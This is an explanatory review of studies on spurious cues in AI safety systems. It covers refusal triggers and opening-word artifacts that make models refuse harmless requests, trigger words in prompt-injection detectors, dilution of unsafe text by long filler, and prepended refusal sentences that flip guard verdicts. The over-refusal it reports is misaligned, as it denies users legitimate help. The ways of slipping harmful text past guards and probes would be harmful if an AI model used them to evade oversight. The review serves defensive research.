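The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 general examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. K between these prompts and truly harmful ones stayed high throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to separate them. In one model, refusal temporarily spread further, and the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training.

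A high K isn't enough to tell which shared feature makes two prompts similar. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated this by removing the harm from training prompts and testing what was left. One of their examples begins, "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" The harm is in the deception, but the model is trained to refuse the whole prompt, including harmless phrases like "Can you help me" and "create a video." Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

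To extract them, the researchers gave each harmful prompt to GPT-4o, which listed the harmless events in the prompt, then rewrote it, changing only what was necessary to remove the harm. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten prompt, the researchers repeated the extraction. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a question about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o added those last words, so the rewritten prompt contains more than the harmless parts of the training prompt.

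GPT-4o then paraphrased each remainder at three distances from the original. The following table shows how often Llama3-Uncensored, a Llama 3 model modified to rarely refuse, refused each version. The last column shows the refusal rates after training on a mixture of refusals and general harmless data.

| Version of the harmless remainder | Before training | After refusals only | After refusals and general data |
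|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Reworded with the same content | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| One element may be missing | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence for triggers, because the same model also refused 96.39% of the most distant paraphrases. It had probably learned to refuse nearly everything, as models trained only on refusals tend to do. The mixed training is more informative, because the refusal rate there fell by 26 points as the paraphrases became less similar to the training prompts.

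However, rewording a remainder without changing its content made almost no difference, so the model seems to have responded more to a prompt's subject and events than to its exact words. A phrase such as "can you help me" may also contribute, but the study didn't vary it on its own.

A second model, Llama 2, showed a similar pattern after mixed training, refusing 66.94% of the remainders but 31.73% of the most distant paraphrases. But before this training it already refused 22.18% of the remainders and only 3.21% of those paraphrases, so mixed training did not cause all of the difference.

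Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama 2 after training it on refusals alone. They compared the activations at the last token of each prompt, from the 15th layer onward, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For each harmless request in Koala, a collection of user dialogues, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar remainders and averaged the similarities. The requests the model refused were closer to the remainders than the requests it answered.

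This agrees with the trigger explanation, but the similarity could also result from the refusals. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to begin its reply, and this model refused almost 95% of the remainders. If its activations at that point already reflect the coming refusal, any two prompts it refuses will look alike, whatever their content. A stronger test would measure the similarities before the refusal training and check whether they predict which requests the model later refuses.

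### Matched harmless examples

If a model learns to refuse harmless content because it appears only in refused prompts, a developer can add examples in which the same content gets an answer. Xue and colleagues used the remainders as training prompts, each with a helpful response. The contrastive augmentation in DeShortcut-Align is similar, and the templates in MSafeTemp also put harmful and harmless terms in the same sentence.

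The training loss combines the two kinds of example:

L = α Σ ℓ(harmful prompt, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless prompt, answer)

Here ℓ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for one example, and α sets the weight of the refusals. At α = 1, the model trains on refusals alone. The mixed training in the previous table used α = 0.2.

The researchers compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset. These are the results for Llama3-Uncensored. Lower is better in every row.

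| Test | Before training | General harmless data | Matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on Koala (user dialogues) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Refusals on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refusals on GSM-8K (school maths) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Refusals on SQL-1K (database code) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
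| Attack success on SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The model trained with matched examples refused far fewer requests on all five harmless tests than the model trained with general data, although there were only about a ninetieth as many matched examples as general ones. It was also somewhat less safe, carrying out nearly six times as many SORRY-Bench requests, though still far fewer than before training.

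Xue and colleagues' results mostly contradict their claim that their method brings refusals below the level of the untrained model. They tested four settings: two models with supervised fine-tuning, Llama 2 with a variant that puts a short agreeable opening before each refusal, and Llama3-Uncensored with reinforcement learning. Across five harmless tests in each setting, 16 of the 20 refusal rates remained above the starting level and two were equal to it. Refusals fell only on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts in Llama 2, from 56% to 39%, and on Koala after reinforcement learning, from 5% to 4.44%.

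The general data also did surprisingly badly, as the model refused almost every school maths problem after training on 22,000 ordinary answers. The models in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* kept their general abilities after training on a similar amount of Alpaca data and four times as many refusals as there were matched examples here. This suggests that Xue and colleagues' weighting of the two datasets may have disadvantaged the general data.

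The printed formula adds up the losses, so 22,000 answers should outweigh a few hundred refusals. The results make more sense if the training averaged each set separately. With α = 0.2 and 250 harmful prompts, each harmful prompt would then have a weight of 0.2/250, or 0.0008. Each general prompt would have a weight of 0.8/22,000, or about 0.000036, so one refusal would count as much as 22 ordinary answers.

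Suppose also that five of the harmful prompts and ten of the general ones are about making videos. Refusals then make up 92% of the total weight of prompts about videos. Doubling the general data wouldn't change this, because the harmless set's total weight is fixed and the share of its prompts about videos stays the same. But if the developer replaces the general data with 250 matched examples, five of them will be about videos, each with a weight of 0.8/250, and the refusals' share falls to 20%. This invented case shows how a small matched set could beat a much larger general one, but also that the advantage might shrink if the general data were weighted better.

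A second comparison avoids that difficulty by changing only how closely the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones. Replacing the remainders with paraphrases that could omit one element raised refusals on Koala from 21.11% to 54.56%. The freest paraphrases raised them to 60.34%, slightly above the rate with the general data. Attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 7.95% to 3.46% with the first set of paraphrases and 4.23% with the freest. Close resemblance therefore explains much of the benefit, and probably some of the loss of safety, since the model has to learn different responses to nearly identical requests.

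Xue and colleagues suggest that the repair worked especially well on maths and database code because words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous but have clear technical meanings. That could be true of database code, but school maths problems rarely contain such words, so the refusals there look more like a general habit of refusing than a reaction to particular words.

The study also detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". An evasive reply without such a phrase counts as an answer when the request is harmless and as a successful attack when it is harmful. The refusal rates may therefore be too low and the attack success rates too high.

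### Opening words in an image dataset

Xue and colleagues' triggers are close to the subject of the harmful prompt, which makes it hard to tell a poor cue from a reasonable suspicion. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the first word of a question can act as a cue, even though it has almost no connection to harm. They studied vision-language models, which take images and text as input, and VLGuard, a common dataset for teaching them to refuse.

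More than 80% of the safe queries in VLGuard begin with "what", and the word "share" appears only in unsafe queries. A model trained on VLGuard could therefore learn to answer questions that begin with "what" and refuse requests that begin with "share", although either opening could introduce the same request. For example, it might refuse the harmless request "Share the drink type in the image".

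The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on safe queries before and after rewriting them to begin with "Share". VQAv2 measures how well a model answers ordinary questions about images.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Refusals, original safe queries | Refusals, beginning with "Share" | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.36% | 0.36% | 78.53% |
| Fine-tuned with VLGuard | 4.48% | 91.76% | 78.23% |
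| Unlearning with NPO | 2.51% | 11.69% | 77.34% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.25% | 7.56% | 77.04% |

The model without safety training, in the first row, is the control. The rewriting had no effect on it, so an awkward or suspicious rewording can't explain the jump to 91.76%. Blurring the images, adding noise or changing their colours moved that figure by less than one point, which confirms that the text was responsible. Replacing "Share" with a blank token also lowered the probability of a refusal.

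A second dataset makes it even less likely that the words' ordinary meanings cause the refusals. Most queries in SPA-VL begin with "what", including many for which the preferred response is a refusal. When Chen and colleagues rewrote harmless test queries to begin with "What", the refusal rate of a model trained on SPA-VL rose from about 39% to 79%. In VLGuard, the same word marks safe queries. The models trained on the two datasets also differ in training method, but a word that marks safe queries in one dataset and raises refusals after training on another is a good example of a construction artifact.

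The researchers did not retrain a model on a version of VLGuard with balanced opening words, which would have been the most direct test of the cause. The evidence is still strong, because they found the imbalance in the training data and changed the model's behaviour by changing the opening word. Such a shortcut can also lead a model to comply with a harmful request that is phrased like the safe ones.

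For a repair, Chen and colleagues turned to machine unlearning, which tries to remove unwanted knowledge from a model without teaching it a particular refusal. They adapted two existing methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) minimises

ℓ = E[ ‖M_θ(x) − c·v‖² ]

where x is a harmful query together with a harmful response, M_θ(x) is the model's activations for it in certain middle layers, v is a random vector and c is a constant. Training pushes the activations for harmful material towards a meaningless direction, while a second loss keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary material the same. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead treats the harmful queries as rejected examples and pushes the model away from its original behaviour on them.

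Neither method uses refusals as training targets, so the model has no refusals to associate with "share". After RMU, the model refused only 7.56% of safe queries beginning with "Share" and scored about 1.5 points lower on VQAv2. Both methods also made the model less likely to give unsafe answers than the original model.

The low refusal rate after RMU is limited evidence of improvement, however, because the model rarely refuses even unsafe queries. It refused 4.75% of them and gave irrelevant replies to 93.96%. If "Share" now triggered an irrelevant reply to a safe query, the refusal rate would not include that error. The VQAv2 score doesn't rule this out either, because the VQAv2 questions were not rewritten to begin with "Share".

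NPO provides better evidence because the model trained with it kept the ability to refuse. It still refused 51.09% of unsafe queries, but only 11.69% of safe queries beginning with "Share". When a request is harmful, users might also prefer an open refusal to an unrelated reply, since a refusal tells them what happened.

### Trigger words in injection detectors

Systems that detect prompt injection face a similar problem, because words such as "override" are common in attacks but also have ordinary uses. Li and colleagues also tested whether such words cause false alarms in five guard models and in Llama-3 and Mistral, with and without the StruQ and SecAlign defences.

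Li and colleagues planned to build counterfactual pairs by inserting a trigger word such as "sudo" into a harmless prompt and a random technical term of similar length into a control version. Their reported results instead compare a baseline of nearly 4,000 harmless prompts from two benchmarks, PINT and WildGuard, with a stress test of 113 harmless prompts from a third benchmark, each with three trigger words. The two sets could differ in subject, length or style as well as in trigger words. Li and colleagues state that the random technical terms did not increase refusals, but they give no figures for that control.

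The guard models flagged far more prompts in the stress test than in the baseline, but the prompts also differed, so the cause is unclear. A second experiment helps clarify it by removing the trigger words from the same 113 prompts. The last column below shows the drop after removal divided by the difference between the stress test and the baseline.

| Guard model | Flagged, baseline prompts | Flagged, stress prompts | Flagged, trigger words removed | Drop as a share of the difference |
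|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 75% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% | 22% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% | More than all of it |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 37% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 4% |

Removing the words lowered ProtectAIv2's rate by 30.1 points, strong evidence that it relies on them. Deepset's rate fell by 0.9 points, or one prompt out of 113. LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% of the prompts without their trigger words, compared with 9.1% of the baseline prompts, so most of its false alarms must come from something else in the stress set. Without the removal experiment, all three guards would have seemed to have the same weakness.

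Deepset and FMOPS also flagged about two thirds of the ordinary harmless prompts. Both were trained on the same small public dataset of injections, and they seem to classify most text as an attack, whether or not it contains trigger words. Removing words can also leave a sentence incomplete or change its meaning, and a guard might react to that.

The results for Llama-3 and Mistral are weaker evidence about over-refusal because the researchers asked these models to judge whether each prompt was an injection, not to carry it out. The instruction described a team of malicious hackers and told the model to adopt a strong security mindset. A false alarm in that setting doesn't show that the model would refuse the same request from a user.

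The reported increases are also calculated differently for the guards and the language models. A guard's increase is its score on the stress prompts minus its score on the baseline prompts, while a language model's is the defended version's score on the stress prompts minus the undefended version's. Mistral with StruQ has a reported increase of 12.39 points, but its own rate rose only from 11.03% on the baseline prompts to 15.04% on the stress prompts. With SecAlign, Mistral flagged none of the stress prompts. Llama-3's rate rose from 0.73% to 12.39% with StruQ and from 0% to 15.93% with SecAlign, compared with 2.15% to 7.08% in the undefended model.

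These results support the conclusion that some detectors depend heavily on trigger words, while others raise false alarms for reasons the tests don't identify. Li and colleagues make a broader claim, that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40–50% across both defended models and guards. But only two of the guards show a difference that large, and one of those two reacted mostly to something else. Each stress prompt also contains three trigger words rather than one.

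### When a word is a fair warning

A model should ignore the word "share", because nobody has reason to think that requests beginning with it are more dangerous outside VLGuard. "Kill" is harder, because people who plan violence may well use it more often than other users do. As with role-play, that can justify a closer look, but the words "Python process" then show that the request is harmless.

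Whether a word is good evidence also depends on where it appears. An instruction to override earlier rules is suspicious in a web page that an assistant was only supposed to summarise, but the word "override" is routine in a programmer's question about a function. A detector that receives the text without its source has to rely more on the words.

Sometimes nothing in a request shows whether it is harmful. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives, and even a perfect understanding of the sentence would not reveal which. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow, instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal based on the user's presumed intent. A suspicious word can then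 lead to a more general answer instead of a refusal.

A test can check whether a model responds to risk or only to a risky subject by keeping the subject fixed. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three biology prompts. Each set keeps the task the same and varies only the biological risk, from benign through borderline to dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). A model that refuses all three prompts is probably reacting to the task or its vocabulary. Refusing only the riskiest prompt suggests that the model is responding to risk, but the wording has to change with the risk, so the model could still be reacting to a new cue.

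*RefusalBench* tested 19 leading models on these prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Differences that large can't all be due to shortcuts. Developers also disagree about how much risk to accept in biology, and three of the models failed to refuse even the 15 prompts included as clear cases for refusal.

A developer may also block harmless requests on purpose. Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards block attempts to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs but allow the same work on source code. Anthropic explains that attackers more often work with compiled programs, and accepts that the rule will stop some innocent users. Those refusals result from the policy. But if the classifier also blocked a question about source code because it contained a word common in attacks, that would be a sign of a shortcut, since the policy allows the question.

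Developers can therefore reduce false alarms by revising the policy, the training data or both. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier, which now triggers on many fewer harmless biology requests. Because the rules and the data changed together, the improvement doesn't show how many of the earlier false alarms came from a broad policy and how many from words that the old data had wrongly tied to harm.

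## Filler text and length in long inputs

Most of the words in a long prompt are filler, so a model trained on stitched data could learn to refuse whenever it sees a certain kind of filler, or whenever the input is long. This is plausible because models have learned similar rules from question layouts and opening words. There is no direct evidence for it yet, since none of the studies in this section trained models on datasets that differed only in the kind of filler. The studies do show that long inputs change what models refuse and detect, but the best-controlled experiments suggest another cause, dilution. The harmful text makes up a smaller share of a long input and so has less influence on the decision.

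### How to tell the explanations apart

Suppose a training set puts every harmful query in encyclopaedia text and every harmless one in a short story, and that the harmful prompts are also longer. A model that judged only the query would respond the same way to all the changes below. The other explanations predict different results:

| Change to the test prompt | Filler style is the cue | Length is the cue | Dilution |
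|---|---|---|---|
| Move a harmful query from encyclopaedia text to a story of the same length | Fewer refusals | No change | No change |
| Move a harmless query from a story to encyclopaedia text of the same length | More refusals | No change | No change |
| Add more of the same filler around a harmful query | No change | More refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Add more of the same filler around a harmless query | No change | More refusals | No change |

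Adding filler often changes the query's position, so an experimenter has to vary position separately. Showing that the cue comes from the training data would also require retraining the model with the filler swapped or mixed, as in the Meta-SecAlign experiment on position.

### What training on LongSafety achieved

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six open chat models with up to 8 billion parameters on LongSafety, their set of stitched long inputs with safe responses. They tested the models on LongSafetyBench, about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with long contexts, and counted how often each model chose the fully safe option. All six models improved, by 3.4 to 15.1 percentage points.

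To test whether the long contexts mattered, the researchers made a second version, LongSafety-short, with the same questions and responses but no contexts. They mixed each version, and each of two existing short safety datasets, with an equal amount of LongAlign, a general long-text dataset. The last two columns show results on SALAD-Bench, a set of short harmful requests, disguised here to get past safeguards. Higher scores are safer in every column.

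| Safety data mixed with LongAlign | Llama-3.1-8B, LongSafetyBench | Qwen2.5-7B, LongSafetyBench | Llama-3.1-8B, SALAD-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| LongSafety-short | 50.4 | 59.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

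Both models kept more than 60% of their gain on LongSafetyBench without the long contexts, so safety filler can't have caused that part. The comparison includes no model trained on LongAlign alone, so LongAlign may account for some of it, but the small gains with the other two datasets suggest that it didn't contribute much. The rest of the gain could come from practice at noticing harm in long texts, from a general habit of caution, or from a cue in the filler.

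Two results make it less likely that a cue in the filler was the main cause. The version with long contexts helped far more on SALAD-Bench, whose short prompts contain no such filler. After training on LongSafety alone, the six models scored an average of 11.9 points higher on task types absent from the training set, but only 1.3 points higher on types it included. Some of the new tasks use crime novels as context, which the training set does not. A rule tied to the training filler should have worked best on the familiar tasks.

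A general habit of caution could explain both results, and LongSafetyBench can't rule this out because the cautious option is correct in most of its tasks. But all six models' scores rose on LongBench, a set of harmless tasks with long texts, so they had not simply started refusing long inputs. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 39.9 to 44.6.

The training set also partly guards against filler text becoming a cue. In the task with Wikipedia introductions, some questions are risky and have safe replies as targets. Others come from TruthfulQA, a set of harmless questions that tempt people into false answers, and have ordinary correct answers as targets. A Wikipedia introduction therefore doesn't determine which kind of response is correct. The law and medicine tasks offer less protection because each uses its own kind of document.

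The other tasks have no such counterpart. For example, an encyclopaedia entry on a political controversy always comes with a request to attack one side. Huang and colleagues did not pair the same document with both a harmful and a harmless question, or put the same question in different kinds of filler. They also did not test for over-refusal, so nobody knows how the trained models treat a harmless question that sounds dangerous and follows a long text.

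### Changing the text around a request

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University varied the context while keeping the request fixed. Their benchmark, also called LongSafety, pairs each of 1,543 risky instructions with a document averaging about 5,400 words. For 400 of the instructions, they compared four conditions: no context, random words, an unrelated document and the original document. The last three were the same length. All four models in this experiment, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, were least safe with the original document. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects.

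This comparison gives little support to the idea that filler style matters, since random words and real prose have very different styles. The relevance of the text had a larger effect, but a relevant document also supplies material for a harmful answer, so it changes more than a surface cue. Because all the instructions were risky, the experiment can't show how the same contexts affect harmless requests.

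The researchers also shortened the contexts, keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. The GPT-4o models' safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed, which doesn't fit a rule based on length.

The benchmark presents each instruction both before and after its document, but it counts a case as safe only if both responses are safe, so its main score can't show the effect of position. This rule also lowers the scores for long inputs. A model that responded safely 70% of the time in each position, independently, would score 49%. The scoring therefore explains part of the fall in Llama-3.1-8B's score from 74.2% without a document to 13.4% with one.

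*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) separated position from length by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents carry out harmful or harmless tasks with simulated tools. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section. Either way, the two models' refusal rates moved in opposite directions, so length doesn't have one general effect on refusals.

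GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%, so the padding damaged its abilities as well. This makes the comparison of padding types harder to interpret, because it measured how fully the agents completed harmful tasks, and a lower score could mean that the model refused or that it got confused. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction as padding, followed by related Wikipedia articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Descriptions of other tasks seem especially likely to confuse an agent. Padding after the task reduced task completion more than padding before it in both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, but this could also reflect either refusal or confusion. The training data for these models is not public, and random tokens are an unlikely kind of filler for safety training.

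*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) is the closest study to a test of every combination of query and filler. It covers assistants that answer questions from retrieved passages. Harmful and harmless queries were each paired with three, five or seven passages, and the number and order of harmful passages varied. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless queries overall, while Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%. Llama's refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages, but passages that were all harmless had little effect on it.

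The surrounding text can therefore make a model refuse a harmless question, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style. The harmful passages come from existing datasets, while a language model wrote the harmless ones under instructions to leave out warnings, so the two differ in source as well as harm. Some refusals may also be unrelated to safety, because the prompt restricts the model to answering from the passages, and harmful passages may not contain the answer to a harmless question.

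### Dilution in guard models

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, provide the strongest evidence for dilution. They tested 13 guard models, two of them at two levels of strictness, on short safe and unsafe texts surrounded by English Wikipedia passages. They varied the total length from 250 to about 32,000 words and placed the short text at five positions. To keep the filler neutral, they discarded any passage flagged by at least one of a set of guard models.

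As a control, they repeated each unsafe text until it filled the whole length. These are the average shares of unsafe inputs that the guards detected, using the strict setting where there were two:

| Input | 250 words | 32,000 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text in neutral filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | −50.94 points |
| Unsafe text repeated to fill the length | 85.41% | 67.50% | −17.91 points |

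Both inputs become equally long, but the unsafe share shrinks only in the first, where detection fell 33 points further. This suggests that dilution caused the 33-point difference and that length itself caused the remaining loss of about 18 points, for example because an input exceeds what a guard can process. On safe texts, the guards' accuracy fell by only 1.3 points on average. Detection varied widely between models. At 32,000 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B still caught 68.9% of unsafe texts, down from 83.7%, while WildGuard caught 0.1%, down from 86.4%. Dilution is not WildGuard's only problem, since nearly 40% of its outputs at that length did not follow the required format and counted as errors.

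Dilution can arise from the way these models read text. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose each of n unsafe tokens receives σ times as much weight as each of m filler tokens. The unsafe text's share of the weight on both is then

A = σn / (σn + m)

Suppose a model gives each unsafe token 20 times as much weight as a filler token (σ = 20), and the input contains 100 unsafe tokens (n = 100). The unsafe text then receives 93% of the attention with 150 filler tokens but only 6% with 31,900, because the filler has far more tokens. Chen and colleagues measured a smaller drop in the six guards they examined, where the unsafe text's share of all attention at the point of decision fell by a factor of three to five.

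However, the control, which repeats the unsafe text, removes the Wikipedia passages as well as the dilution. If guards had learned that encyclopaedic prose is safe, their detection would also fall further with the neutral filler than in the control. Other experiments by Chen and colleagues help to address this possibility.

In one test, hiding everything except the unsafe text and the guard's own template raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2% on inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words. Showing the same amount of filler instead of the unsafe text lowered detection to 24.0%, so a shorter input alone did not help. Another test left the filler in place and multiplied the attention on the unsafe text in a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that assign attention weights. Detection rose by up to 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This gain is much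 smaller than the original loss, but it shows that attention to the unsafe text affects the verdict even when the filler stays the same.

The researchers also compared filler made of random Wikipedia passages with filler on subjects related to the unsafe text. Guards detected more of the unsafe text when the filler was related, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on the length. Chen and colleagues suggest that related passages keep the idea of risk active. Related documents had the opposite effect on the chat models in the Tsinghua study, but those models were writing answers and could draw on the documents.

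Finally, the researchers put the same texts into conversations, program code and Chinese Wikipedia passages. This is the test in which the query stays the same and the filler changes. The table gives the average detection of unsafe text by six guards:

| Filler | 250 words | 2,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| Program code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
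| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

Detection fell in every kind of filler, as expected from dilution, but at each length it was at least 15 points higher in code than in conversations. A learned association with the filler could explain this gap, for instance if conversations in the guards' training data were mostly safe. An unsafe English sentence may also stand out more in code than in conversations. The comparison uses about 50 unsafe texts at each length. It includes no safe texts, so a guard that had become more suspicious of everything near code would produce the same pattern.

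Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, avoided the contrast in style between harmful text and filler by drawing both from the same dataset within each input. They gave three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences from online posts and comments and asked which ones were harmful. The models found fewer of the harmful sentences when the researchers added harmless ones and kept the number of harmful ones fixed. They found more when the harmful share rose from 5% to 50% at a fixed length. Dilution therefore occurs even when the filler and the harmful text have the same source, and its effect is separate from that of total length. The models were prompted to find harmful sentences rather than trained as guards, so the result supports the mechanism but not the exact figures in *LongGuard*.

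Position also mattered in both studies. Guards checking a prompt detected unsafe text better near either end than in the middle. The gap was 6.7 points at 250 words and 30.9 points at 16,000. In the lists of sentences, Llama 3 did best with harmful sentences at the beginning and worst with those at the end. Neither pattern matches the rule that SecAlign's models learned, which was to give less weight to whatever came last.

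### Detectors trained on short text

The same problem appears in probes, which take a language model's activations as input instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts and tested them on requests surrounded by code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

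The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the mean. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +4 each, and all other tokens score −1. The mean is 1.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, and the probe flags the prompt. The mean is almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and the probe misses the request even though its scores haven't changed. A probe that averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average would still return 4.

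Results from the study follow this logic:

| How the probe combines its scores | Long training data | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | No | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | No | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average | Yes | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | No | 3.03% | 1.23% |
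| Attention probe, switched after training to the highest-scoring tokens | No | 0.0% | 43.97% |

The windowed probe was trained only on short prompts, yet it missed just 3.03% of the harmful long ones. The short training data was therefore sufficient for detecting harmful requests, and the averaging in the other probes hid the signal. A learned association with repository filler can't explain the failures, because no training prompts contained such filler. The last row shows the opposite risk. Among 900,000 tokens, a few will score highly by chance, so a probe that uses only the highest scores raises many false alarms.

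Large models that read the text themselves also varied, so severe dilution is not inevitable. With a fixed detection prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of the long harmful prompts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06%, slightly less than its 8.58% on short ones.

Training on long inputs also worked, at 22 times the cost of training on short ones, but it lets a probe learn from the filler. The harmful and harmless test prompts both contain code repositories, so the presence of code doesn't distinguish them, but they differ in two other ways. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests before the code, after it or just before the last repository, but placed harmless requests only before or after it. They also had Gemini choose repositories related to each request, so a request for an attack may come with more security code. If the long training data was built the same way, a probe could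 have relied on either difference and still had low error rates on similar prompts.

*AprielGuard* (2025) describes a ServiceNow guard model trained on synthetic inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. In its training data, 71% of conversations are labeled safe, compared with 49% of standalone prompts, so the type of input partly predicts the label. Counting labels by input length and source of filler would show whether those features do too.

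## The wording of model responses

A guard model that judges responses can pick up cues from the response as well as the prompt. When the safe responses in its training data come from models that refuse and the harmful ones from models that comply, refusal wording or even just one model's writing style can predict the label.

### Refusals in two guard datasets

Feng and colleagues counted labels in two datasets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training set for GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

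| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

Every refusal in WildGuardMix is labeled harmless, as are all but 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train. A rule that labels every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right for 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

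The labels may all be correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. But a response can refuse and then give the dangerous information anyway, so refusal wording is a good cue for recognising refusals but a poor one for judging harm. WildGuardMix has no example that would teach a guard this difference. The 114 exceptions in GR-Train suggest that harmful responses with refusal wording do occur, though some could be labelling errors.

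### How often guards made the error

In their insertion test, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to the beginning of 282 harmful responses. They counted a failure if a guard model correctly classified the original response as harmful but changed its classification with at least one of three refusal sentences. As a control, they added three sentences that didn't refuse anything.

| Guard | Training data | Failures with a refusal added | Failures with a control sentence added |
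|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Not public | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Not public | 6.38% | 4.26% |
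| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Not public | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Not public | 6.03% | 3.90% |

These are shares of all harmful responses, including those the guard missed from the start. WildGuard originally caught 67.38% of them, so the added refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The control sentences had almost no effect on WildGuard, so the refusals must have caused nearly all of these errors. For the two Nemotron guards, a refusal had little more effect than any other sentence.

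WildGuard made more errors when the added sentence expressed a refusal more completely, which suggests that it responds to the idea of refusing and not just to single words. But it doesn't always mistake the whole response for a refusal. It gives a separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal, and in 38% of the cases where its harm verdict changed, its refusal verdict stayed the same. The share was 81% for the larger Qwen3Guard model.

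### Whether the training data caused the difference

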